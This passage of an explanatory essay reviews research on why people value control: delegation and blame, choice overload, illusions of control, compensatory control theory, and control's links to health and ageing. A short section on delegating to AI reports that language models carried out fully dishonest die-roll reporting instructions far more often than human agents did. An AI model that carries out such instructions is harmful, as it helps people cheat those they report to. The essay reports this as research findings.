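In the experiment, neither shape was better in any way people could discover, so picking one gave them no real influence over their earnings. They were paying for the act of choosing, or for a feeling of control.

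Whether people value deciding about losses as much as about gains depends on the measure. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. People may still pay as much to decide about losses as about gains, since they can pay to make a decision without being happier with its result. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the intrinsic value of decision rights varies with the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people face gains or losses, so there is probably no single control premium.

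### Regret and blame

People also give decisions away, sometimes to someone who knows no more than they do. In the eight experiments in *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2018), people delegated more when a choice was difficult, regardless of how important it was or how expert the other person was.

The difference between disappointment and regret may explain why people delegate choices. A person is disappointed when a choice turns out badly, whoever made it, but regrets it only if they feel responsible. Letting someone else choose between two equally appealing ice creams doesn't make disappointment less likely, but it can spare the person the regret of having picked the wrong one. Anticipated disappointment and anticipated regret both contributed to delegation, but only anticipated regret led to it directly.

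In a pilot study, Steffel and Williams asked 196 people to imagine disliking an ice cream that either they or a server called Jenny had picked. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had picked it and 4.52 if Jenny had. They rated Jenny's responsibility at 1.69 if they had picked it and 3.27 if she had. Delegating shifted some of the responsibility to Jenny, but people still held themselves more responsible than her even when she had picked the flavour.

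People are more inclined to delegate a choice when it affects someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) adds that they delegated only to people of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the outcome. They avoided delegating to subordinates because they expected to be blamed anyway.

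That last result separates the wish to avoid blame from the wish to avoid effort. A subordinate can save someone the trouble of deciding just as well as a superior can, so if people had mainly wanted to avoid the work, they should have been willing to delegate to subordinates.

### Decisions nobody wants to make

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed interviews with 19 parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The nine parents in the United States, who had made that decision themselves, felt worse than the ten in France, whose doctors had made it for them.

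The two countries differed in other ways that could explain this. French doctors gave parents less information, American parents dealt with more frequent changes of medical team, and people in the two cultures may trust doctors to different degrees. Botti and colleagues also ran three laboratory studies that randomly assigned students to imagine either making the decision or having doctors make it. The students who imagined deciding also reported more negative feelings. Imagining such a loss is a poor substitute for living through it, but random assignment rules out the differences between the countries as an explanation for the students' results.

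American parents may have felt more responsible than their control over the outcome warranted. Doctors often offered to withdraw treatment when a baby was very likely to die anyway, yet the parents experienced the decision as one between life and death. A person can thus suffer from feeling that they caused something they had little influence over.

Being spared the decision did not fully satisfy people either. They disliked making it, but they also resented losing the option to make it.

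### Too many jams

Large sets of options can also put people off choosing. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported the best-known example in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. The large display attracted 60% of passing customers and the small one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Overall, about 2 of every 100 passing customers bought jam with the large display and 12 with the small one.

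Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 of them in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), the average effect was close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman looked for the source of those differences in *Choice overload* (2015) and found that large sets are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, and when people don't know what they want. The results also depended on whether people had come to buy or only to browse. Having many options is therefore not a burden in general.

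Choice overload, even where it occurs, is weak evidence against a desire for control. The customers who left without jam had not asked anyone to choose for them, and the larger display had attracted more customers than the smaller one. However, Steffel and Williams found that people are less likely to opt out of a difficult choice when they can delegate it, which suggests that some want the product but don't want to choose it themselves.

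### Outweighed or absent?

People may hand over a decision even when they value making it. Suppose Ana values deciding at £2.50 but dreads being blamed for a mistake as much as losing £4. She will pay up to £1.50 for someone else to decide. Ben doesn't care about deciding and dreads blame as much as losing £1.50, so he will pay the same. If the experimenter removes the blame, Ana will pay up to £2.50 to decide and Ben will pay nothing. The effort of deciding and the fear of making a mistake can also hide a liking for control.

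To test whether people who have just delegated a difficult decision still value control over it, an experimenter could offer them the decision again without the burdens of deciding. Deciding and delegating would have the same known odds and take the same time and effort. Nobody else would know who had decided, and the person would never learn how the rejected option would have turned out. If people now gave up money to decide, responsibility had been outweighing their liking for control. If they remained indifferent or still preferred to delegate, they placed no intrinsic value on control over that decision, though they might still value control over other decisions.

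The experiment with the shapes came fairly close to these conditions, since people saw no results and had no one to answer to, and they did pay to decide. But few people would be very upset about choosing the wrong shape, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would behave after a decision they had desperately wanted to avoid.

Another good test would be to offer people who delegate a decision the power to take it back. Someone who could have stopped a bad decision is still partly to blame for it, so people who delegate to escape blame should prefer to give up that power too, while people who only want to avoid the effort have no reason to. Suppose people delegated a painful choice and then paid to keep a veto, even though they knew the adviser would do exactly what they would have done. The veto could not be insurance against a bad decision, so paying for it would suggest that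 they value control apart from the act of choosing. The resentment that Botti and colleagues found points in this direction, but it does not show that people would pay to keep control.

### Delegating to AI systems

People can be more willing to cheat when they delegate a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls, with higher reported numbers earning more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they could only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

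People using the goal setting still decided how far to pursue profit and kept the money, but they didn't specify the lie themselves. This looks more like the avoidance of responsibility that Steffel and Williams describe than a loss of interest in control, although a vague setting may also have left some people unsure what the machine would do. Dishonesty increased whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the increase can't be due only to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

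The same research compared human agents with large language models instructed in ordinary language. The models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the exact rates may no longer apply. But the comparison shows that a human agent may refuse an instruction, so a person who delegates to a more compliant machine keeps more control over the result.

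*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites the best-known evidence on a right to override, which is earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). They found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could adjust the predictions a little. How much they could adjust made little difference. If people had wanted the adjustment mainly to correct the algorithm's errors, they should have cared more about its size.

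People in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues were similarly insensitive to how much control they had, since they still liked to pick a picture when the computer often swapped it for another. A small right to intervene may therefore be enough to make people comfortable with delegating, even if it gives them little influence over the outcome. The people who could adjust the algorithm's predictions may also have believed that a small correction was all the algorithm needed. An experimenter could separate these explanations by truthfully telling people that adjustments make the predictions worse on average, and seeing whether they would still pay for the right to make them.

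## Illusions of control and the search for order

Someone who adjusts an algorithm's predictions may think the corrections help when they do nothing or make the predictions worse. Psychologists call this an illusion of control, which means believing in a contingency that does not exist or overestimating one that does. Experimenters measure it by comparing the contingency a person reports with the actual one. If a button has no effect on a light (ΔP = 0) and a person thinks pressing it raises the chance of light by 0.4, the person has overestimated the contingency by 0.4.

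Illusions of control could explain part of the preference for choice, because people who think choosing improves their odds have a reason to choose even if they don't value choice itself.

### How the illusion can arise without a motive

In 1965, the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and William Ward gave people two buttons and showed them after each press whether they had scored. People then judged how much control they had over scoring. Their judgments rose with the number of times they had scored, and barely depended on how much their choice of button affected the outcome.

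Someone with no particular wish for control could also make this mistake. In an invented example, a light comes on in 75% of turns whether or not the person presses a button. Over 100 turns, the person presses it 80 times.

| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No press | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The light came on in 60 of the 80 turns with a press and 15 of the 20 without, so ΔP = 60/80 − 15/20 = 0. But a person who doesn't work out both rates will mostly remember pressing and seeing the light, which happened 60 times. Counting all the turns more carefully may not help, because 65 fitted the idea that the button works (60 with both press and light, 5 with neither) and only 35 did not. If the person had pressed 20 times instead of 80, those totals would have been reversed, although the button would have been just as useless. They would also have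 been reversed if the person had pressed 80 times but the light had come on in only 25% of turns, with or without a press.

The illusion in this example therefore requires both frequent action and frequent success. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that experiments have found that this combination strengthens the illusion, and that instructions to think analytically weaken it. A person who wants the light will naturally press often for that reason, rather than from a desire for control.

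People who do compare the two rates can still be misled by chance. Suppose someone presses eight times, sees the light six times, and then leaves the button alone for two turns. The light comes on in both of those turns with probability 0.56, in one with probability 0.38 and in neither with probability 0.06. The apparent ΔP is then −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75. These average zero, but a negative contingency is also a form of control, so people who report the amount of control and ignore its direction would report 0.28 on average. When the true amount is zero, every mistake about it is an overestimate. (When an act fully determines the outcome, every mistake is an underestimate.)

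Prior expectations can have a similar effect. Most buttons do something, and an experimenter who asks how much control a button gives implies that it may give some. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the button works, and that a working button would have a ΔP of 0.5. Their best estimate of the contingency is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If they press on every turn, and expect the light to follow 75% of presses whether the button works or not, nothing that happens can change this estimate, which is wrong but not unreasonable. Pressing a useless button also usually does less harm than ignoring a useful one.

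Psychologists have also proposed that people overestimate their control because they want it, or because lacking it makes them anxious. This may well be true in some cases, but coincidence, small samples and sensible expectations can all produce an illusion of control too, so the illusion alone is not evidence of such a motive.

### Depression and accurate judgment

If people overestimate their control to protect their mood, people who are already depressed might judge it more accurately. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Yvonne Abramson seemed to find this pattern, which psychologists call depressive realism. As *Moderately more than you wanted to know* recounts, they gave students a button that might or might not influence a light. Depressed students judged its influence fairly well, while the other students tended to overestimate it.

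Even a reliable difference between the groups would not establish a motive, because depressed people may press the button less often. In the example above, pressing 20 times instead of 80 cuts the number of turns that seem to confirm the button's influence from 65 to 35.

The difference may not be reliable. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested depressive realism in two new samples. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the other. InsideHook adds that it is debatable whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 study.

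### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. This differs slightly from overestimating a contingency, because a man who thinks he was born lucky may overestimate his chance of winning a raffle without believing that anything he does affects it.

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers paid $1 each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people picked their own card, and the experimenter gave cards matching those picks to the other 26 people. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

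These prices are hard to interpret as beliefs about the odds. If a ticket was worth the $1 it cost, someone who asked for $8.67 based only on its chance of winning must have thought that chance was almost nine times higher than it was. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have picked a player they liked and wanted to keep the card. They may also have expected to regret selling a winning ticket more if they had chosen it themselves.

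In another of Langer's experiments, people did not choose their lottery tickets. Some learned their three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Clark and Wohl report that 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, against 32% of the second, and that the first group was also more confident of winning. Waiting for the numbers gave people more time to become attached to the ticket, but no influence over the draw.

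### Does choosing raise confidence?

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choice itself makes people feel more likely to succeed. In the first nine, people either chose or were given lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel, or identical-looking chocolates. Choosing did not make them rate their chances higher, bet more, or expect to enjoy the chocolate more.

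The measures could detect a difference. In a tenth experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet some of it on a number. When all six numbers had the same chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number. When some numbers had better odds than others, people bet 25 cents if they could choose the number and 20 cents if they could not.

Choosing did seem to matter in four experiments with a prize hidden in one of several identical boxes. With three boxes, people who had chosen theirs put its chance of winning at 35.6% on average, against 32.1% for people who had received one at random. This looks like a small illusion of control, but it could appear even if choosing changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 10 people in 100 believe from the start that the middle box has a 60% chance and the other two have 20% each, and that everyone else believes the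 chances are equal. If they can choose, those 10 take the middle box, and the average estimate for a person's own box is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 33.3% = 36%.

If they receive boxes at random, the 10 average 33.3%, like everyone else. In this example, choice lets people act on a mistaken belief they already had.

The last two experiments tested whether choosing creates the illusion by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. If it does, people should give their favourite box a higher chance after choosing, but they did not. In the final experiment, the average estimate for the most likely box was 38.0% before people had a box, 37.3% after they had chosen one and 40.6% after they had received one at random.

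Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated that experiment with 3,064 people. Despite the instructions, 20.7% gave the boxes unequal chances before selection, 22.0% after choosing a box and 22.2% after receiving one. Monson and colleagues also measured passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars determine what happens. People with higher superstition scores were more likely to give unequal estimates, as were people with more signs of problem gambling. Any unequal estimate counted, even from people who thought their own box was less likely to win, so the experiment detected mistaken beliefs about chance in general, not only beliefs about control.

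Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself has little effect, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues refuted a position Langer did not quite hold. Real lottery players pick birthdays because those numbers already seem special, and Langer treated choice as one of several features that make a game of chance feel like a game of skill. The 17 experiments did not test the other features, such as competition and active involvement, or tasks in which people press a button repeatedly and coincidences can accumulate.

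These results make it less likely that people in the two-stage experiments liked to choose because they thought it improved their odds, at least when the options looked equally good. But Klusowski and colleagues also found a case where most people preferred not to choose. Of 152 people who could choose a chocolate themselves or have one picked at random, 69% preferred the random pick. The chocolates looked identical, so choosing may have seemed like pointless work.

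### Order as a substitute for control

People who read their horoscope may feel that events follow a plan, even though they gain no influence over the future. According to compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008, this sort of belief can make up for a lack of personal control.

The theory assumes that people need to see the world as orderly rather than random. Feeling in control of their own lives normally helps to satisfy that need. When something undermines that feeling, they find randomness harder to ignore, which makes them anxious. They then put more faith in another source of order, such as a God who intervenes in events, a government that keeps things running, or a pattern that connects what has happened, and their anxiety subsides.

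If the theory is right, losing control should strengthen belief in a God who controls events more than belief in a God who only created the universe. *Compensatory control*, a later statement of the theory, adds that the effect should come specifically from losing control, not from other threats or unpleasant experiences. The sources of order should also substitute for one another, so that people who can rely on their government need God less.

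Kay and colleagues (2008), in *God and the government*, asked one group of people to recall a recent good event in their lives that they had controlled, and another group to recall one that they had not. The second group then expressed more belief in a God who controls events, but no more belief in God as a creator. Each group had only nine people.

*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. Landau, Kay and Whitson later combined 55 studies of threats to control and found a moderate average effect (r = 0.24).

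### The failed replications

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found that threatening people's sense of control did not affect magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect agents that are not there. They also reanalysed the 55 studies and found strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Correcting for this bias reduced the average correlation to 0.19.

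*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues, 2018) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment on belief in God, with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The table shows their average belief in a controlling God on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Recalled an event they controlled | Recalled an event they did not control |
|---|---|---|
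| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

After adjusting for how religious participants were, the data were more likely if recalling an uncontrolled event had no effect on belief than if it increased belief, by a factor of about 5 in the Dutch sample and about 11 in the American sample.

The experiment failed at the first step, which was to lower people's sense of control. People agreed that they had much less control over the recalled event in one condition than in the other, but they felt just as much in control of their lives. This is not very surprising, since one participant recalled something as minor as a neighbour secretly paying for dinner. The experiment therefore shows that this way of threatening control does not work, and leaves open what happens when people really lose control of something important.

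In 2008, Kay and colleagues measured felt control in a separate group because they reasoned that people who had just affirmed their belief in God would already have restored their sense of control. Hoogeveen and colleagues reply that belief did not increase in their study, so there was no sign that control had been restored. Excluding people who could not think of a suitable event made no difference, and neither did accounting for time spent on the task, which counts against another possible defence, that people need to be able to recall such an event easily.

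The replication may have failed because it asked about good events. *Lacking Control* reports two experiments in which people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns when the situation was bad, and fewer when it was good. But Kay and colleagues also asked about good events, so this explanation doesn't account for their original result.

Correlations have held up somewhat better. In the American sample, people who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but the relationship was weak, and it was absent in the Dutch sample. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that Dutch people may get their sense of order from the state or from science. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who believes God has planned everything has reason to feel less in control.

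The evidence on conspiracy beliefs is similar. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined published and unpublished studies and found that lack of control had an average effect close to zero. Yet Dolan (2025), in *Chronic unmet psychological needs are linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs*, describes a study that followed people over time and found that changes in their sense of control were related to later changes in their conspiracy beliefs. Following the same people rules out stable differences between them, such as personality, as an explanation, but a change such as losing a job could still affect both.

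The most recent experimental test also failed to find the predicted effect. Earlier research had suggested that people who are especially afraid of being exploited could trust others more if they felt in control. Nuding, Williams and Gollwitzer (2025), in *Can You Take Back Control?*, affirmed people's control in two studies, but this did not reduce the effect of the fear on trust in either study.

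There is little reliable evidence that a brief loss of control makes people turn to God or see patterns. People who chronically feel powerless may still be drawn to beliefs that make the world seem orderly, but the evidence does not yet establish cause and effect.

### When control and predictability conflict

Clark and Wohl describe gamblers who interpret a losing streak as a sign that a win is due. Some psychologists call this secondary control, because it makes events seem more predictable to people who cannot change them. But predicting an outcome does not change its likelihood, so secondary control is not control in the sense of contingency. Prediction and control often go together, since a person who controls a lamp also knows when it will light, and a desire for one can easily look like a desire for the other.

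Control and predictability can occur separately, as in the case of two machines that give out sweets. The left one has a button, and on each turn it gives a sweet with probability 0.8 if the player presses the button and 0.2 if not. The right one has no button. It gives a sweet on four turns in a row and nothing on the fifth, then repeats. A player who always presses gets as many sweets from the left machine as from the right, on average. The left machine offers a contingency of 0.6, but the player never knows for certain whether a sweet will come. The right machine is completely predictable, although the player has no control over it.

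People who want control should prefer the left machine, and people who want an orderly world should prefer the right one. But some people might like the left machine only for its suspense. An experimenter could test this by adding a third machine that gives a sweet at random on 80% of turns, whatever the player does. Its outcome is as uncertain as the left machine's when the player presses, so suspense could not explain a preference for the left machine over this one.

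Compensatory control theory does not clearly predict which machine people would choose. If order is the basic need and personal control is one way to meet it, the right machine should satisfy them, and they would value control only as a means to order. But in a recent restatement of the theory, Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that seeing the world as orderly restores the basis for personal control and the pursuit of goals. People might then want order for the sake of control, since an unpredictable world is hard to influence. Evidence that powerless people turn to God would fit either version.

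A belief in predestination forces the same choice between order and control on a larger scale, because it offers an ordered world that the believer cannot influence. Passive superstition also offers order without control, so the superstitious people who gave the boxes unequal chances may have been looking for order more than control.

Gunnar's experiment with the noisy toy comes closest to comparing control with predictability directly. One-year-olds approached the toy more readily if they could start it themselves, but not if a signal merely warned them that it was about to start. Control therefore seems to appeal for reasons beyond predictability, unless the infants only valued being able to keep the toy quiet.

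## Perceived control, health and old age

Psychologists have also studied whether control keeps people healthy, particularly in old age, but their studies measure different things. A hospital patient with a bell for calling the nurse has actual control if the bell works, and perceived control if she thinks it does. Separately, she has a general belief about how much control she has over her life, which researchers measure with questionnaire items such as "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me". An experimenter can change actual control by repairing or disconnecting the bell, but the large studies of ageing mostly measure the general belief, which also reflects a lifetime of money, health and luck.

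### Two floors of a nursing home

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing left to decide. They picked two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and decided at random which floor would get which treatment (World Database of Happiness, *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*). The home's administrator then called a meeting on each floor.

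On the fourth floor, she told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their furniture, where to meet guests and what to do with their time, and each could have a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Those residents also got plants, but the staff watered them.

Three weeks later, ratings showed an overall improvement in 93% of the fourth-floor group, while 71% of the second-floor group had become more debilitated. The fourth-floor group was also more alert and active and reported greater well-being. The experiment can't show what produced the difference, because the fourth-floor residents simultaneously received a speech, some choices and a living thing to care for. Some of the difference may also have come from harm to the second-floor residents, who had heard that other people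 would take care of everything.

The follow-up made the experiment famous. After 18 months, 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15%), compared with 13 of 44 in the comparison group (30%). Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that this difference was highly significant, with a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result is from what would be expected by chance, and one that large would occur in about 1 in 600 studies if the treatment had no effect. A year later they published a correction that lowered the z-score to 1.73, which would occur in about 1 in 12. They called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious interpretation.

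Few people noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne pointed out that Google listed 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still reported that the intervention had improved the residents' longevity.

In *Hotels and houseplants*, Mike Hall concludes from the corrected figure that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because a study with 20 deaths could easily miss a real effect. His other objection, that the random draw assigned floors rather than people, is more damaging. Anything else that differed between the floors, such as the staff or the fitness of the residents, could have affected the death rates. Even the corrected calculation treats the residents as 91 independent cases, although the comparison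 is closer to one between two cases, as with the monkeys raised in groups.

### Visits that came to an end

In the same year as Langer and Rodin's experiment, Richard Schulz published a study that separated control from predictability. College students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. One group of residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group had no say but knew in advance when the visitor would come, and a third received visits at random times. These three groups received about the same amount of visiting, and a fourth group had no visitors.

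Residents who could schedule their visits did better on measures of health and well-being than those who had random visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect their visitor did about as well, so for pleasant events like these, being able to predict the visits seems to have been enough, even without control over them.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents two to three and a half years after the experiment began. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that this differed from Langer and Rodin's result because residents lost control over a student's visits when the visits ended, but could go on seeing themselves as responsible for their own rooms and daily lives after the researchers left.

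The residents who had only known the timetable also declined, though they had no control to lose, so the study doesn't quite support the conclusion that granting control and then withdrawing it is worse than never granting it. The end of the visits alone can't explain the decline either, because the residents with random visits also lost their visitors and didn't decline in the same way. Perhaps people suffer when something they have come to rely on disappears, whether or not they controlled it, but the groups were small, so even this is uncertain. Anyone who plans to give frail people new control for the length of a research project has reason to think about what happens afterwards.

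### The button nobody pressed

People who object to traffic noise may happily go to a deafening concert. Singer and Glass, in *Stress and the Family*, use this sort of contrast to explain why scientists have trouble defining what is stressful. In experiments published around 1970, they exposed people to loud, unpredictable bursts of noise for about 25 minutes. Some people could press a button to end the noise, but the experimenters said they would rather people didn't, and in the best-known version nobody did.

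During the noise, people with and without the button got used to the bursts and did their tasks about equally well. Afterwards, in quiet, those who had had no button gave up much sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, and they missed more errors when proofreading.

Since nobody pressed the button, both groups heard the same noise, and it can't have mattered whether the button was connected. The benefit must have come from what people believed. They may have felt in control, or just safe because they knew the noise could not become unbearable. An experimenter could test these explanations by promising a third group that somebody else would stop the noise if it distressed them. If the promise worked as well as the button, safety would be the better explanation.

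Predictability also helps. *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness* reports that noise impaired people's later performance only when they could neither control nor predict it. Lack of control had a stronger effect than unpredictability.

Outside the laboratory, cause and effect are harder to separate. *Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people, found that some effects of aircraft noise were more closely related to how much control people felt they had over it than to how loud it was. But these effects may themselves reduce people's sense of control, because someone kept awake by planes every night has good reason to conclude that nothing can be done about the noise.

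### Control at work and heart disease

The most extensive research on control and physical illness concerns jobs. In the late 1970s, the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that work damages health when it combines high demands with low control, meaning little authority to make decisions and little opportunity to use one's skills. He called this combination job strain.

The idea that control affects health owes much of its influence to Whitehall II, a study of more than 10,000 British civil servants. Hans Bosma and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who had low job control on two occasions had 1.93 times the odds of later coronary heart disease of people who had high control both times. The association remained after adjusting for employment grade, and it also appeared when personnel managers, rather than the workers themselves, rated the jobs. Job demands were unrelated to the disease.

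Job rank alone can produce an association between low control and heart disease. In a hypothetical company with equal numbers of clerks and managers, 8% of clerks and 4% of managers develop heart disease, regardless of how much control they have. If 80% of clerks and 20% of managers have low control, 7.2% of people with low control will develop the disease, 1.5 times the 4.8% rate among those with high control. Comparing clerks only with other clerks would solve the problem here, but real clerks also differ in income, childhood circumstances and existing illness. Someone with undiagnosed heart disease may struggle at work and lose responsibilities as a result.

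*The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) pooled the most informative studies, all of which accounted for at least age, sex and social position. The effects were much smaller than the one from Whitehall II.

| Exposure at work | Studies | Relative risk of heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low control | 20 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.18 |
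| High demands | 16 | 1.03 | 0.96–1.11 |
| Job strain (both) | 21 | 1.14 | 1.06–1.23 |

If 50 in every 1,000 people with high control developed heart disease, a relative risk of 1.10 would mean that 55 in every 1,000 people with low control would develop it. The odds ratio from Whitehall II would mean about 92, although that ratio compares more extreme groups.

Even these small effects may not be causal. Job strain was linked to an 18% higher risk in studies that asked workers about their own jobs, but only a 6% higher risk in studies that gave everyone in an occupation the same score. The second method prevents a worker's low mood or poor health from affecting his own score, but it also misses real differences between jobs within an occupation, so it may underestimate the effect. The risk was higher in studies with lower participation, and there were some signs of publication bias. The central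 idea of Karasek's model is that high demands and low control do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Three studies tested this, and none found that they did. Bonde and colleagues conclude that any true effect is small at most.

Experiments would be better evidence. *Psychosocial stress at work and cardiovascular diseases* mentions limited data on workplaces that tried to give people more say or reduce the demands on them, where measures such as blood pressure improved. Nobody checked whether these changes led to fewer heart attacks. The rat experiments are some reason for caution about the mechanism, since control over shocks did not change the rats' stress hormones or heart rate.

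### Who lives longer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, followed 22,793 Americans, nearly all middle-aged or older, for up to 12 years, during which 5,027 died. After adjustment for health, habits and education, the quarter of people with the strongest general sense of control over their lives had a death rate 21% lower than the quarter with the weakest. The two middle quarters fell in between. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* also found lower mortality over 11 years among older people who felt more in control.

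Illness could explain much of the link between perceived control and mortality, which Li and colleagues describe as causal. One item on their questionnaire was "I can do the things that I want to do". A woman who disagrees because she can no longer climb her own stairs is accurately reporting a lost ability, and she is also more likely to die soon. The researchers adjusted for health, but mainly through people's own ratings, which they reduced to good or bad in the main analysis.

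Li and colleagues also found that, compared with people whose scores stayed exactly the same, those whose scores rose had a 42% lower death rate and those whose scores fell had an 81% higher one. This is weaker evidence for an effect of control on survival than the first comparison, though they regard it as confirmation. The scores changed during the same years as the deaths, and a final illness takes away a person's control before it kills them, so falling scores would precede many deaths even if beliefs about control had no effect on survival. Another problem is that some people died before they could answer a second questionnaire, so the analysis either left them out or classified them without a later score.

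Recent reforms in care homes change actual control, as Langer and Rodin tried to do. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) reports that adverse health events fell after a home changed its layout and routines to make life more homelike and give residents more control over it. In another American facility, residents gained control over things such as when to get up and have breakfast. Such reforms may well be worthwhile however they work, but they also change the building and how staff treat residents. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to increase residents' control in a random selection of many homes and change nothing else.

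### When control does harm

In 1958, Joseph Brady and colleagues reported that monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a lever developed stomach ulcers, while their yoked partners did not. People often cited these "executive monkeys" as a warning about the burdens of responsibility. But Brady had given the lever to the monkeys that pressed fastest in a preliminary test, and these may have been prone to ulcers anyway. When Jay Weiss assigned rats to the two roles at random about a decade later, the rats with control developed fewer ulcers than their partners.

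Weiss also found an exception, in which rats with control had more ulcers than yoked rats, although both received the same shocks. This happened when the response that ended or prevented a long shock also brought a brief one. Control seems to protect an animal less, or even harm it, when the controlling response is painful and gives no clear sign of success.

Something similar may happen to people who doubt their abilities. John Schaubroeck and Deryl Merritt found in 1997 that when job demands were high, control was associated with lower blood pressure in workers who were confident they could do the job, and with higher blood pressure in those who were not. In a later study, Schaubroeck and colleagues found that control also failed to protect workers who tended to blame themselves when things went wrong. More authority mostly gives such workers more chances to fail with nobody else to blame.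 These studies are observational, but they fit the experiments in which people who imagined making a tragic medical decision felt worse than people who imagined doctors making it.

### Good for people, or wanted by them?

None of these studies measured whether people wanted control. People sometimes don't want vaccines that would protect them, or want cigarettes that shorten their lives, so even proof that control lengthens life would not show whether anyone values it for its own sake. Such proof would also make that harder to test, because a longer life would be one more instrumental reason to seek control.

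The health benefits of perceived control could support the argument that evolution favored a desire for control. But the evidence here mostly concerns heart disease and death in later life, when natural selection acts only weakly because most people have already had their children. The best estimates of the effect of job control on health are also small.

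## Does empowerment explain the evidence?

Psychologists who study the preference for choice can usually say that one situation offers more control than another, but not how much more. Empowerment measures the difference in bits, so the idea that people and animals want empowerment leads to predictions that experiments can contradict.

Suppose an individual wants empowerment in addition to food, money and other rewards. In the equation for the two-stage experiment, the bonus b would then grow with the number of bits. Five predictions follow from the definition:

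- More outcomes are better, as long as the individual can reach them and tell them apart.
- Noise makes control less attractive, because it lowers empowerment.
- The goodness of the outcomes does not affect the bonus, since the formula contains no rewards.
- Options count even if the individual never takes them, because empowerment depends on what it could do.
- The bonus does not fade with familiarity.

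### Control over a picture

The third experiment by Munuera and colleagues, in which the computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had picked, tests the prediction about noise. The swaps work like the faulty wiring described earlier, so if s is the probability of a swap, empowerment over the final picture is

1 − s × log₂(1/s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1/(1 − s)).

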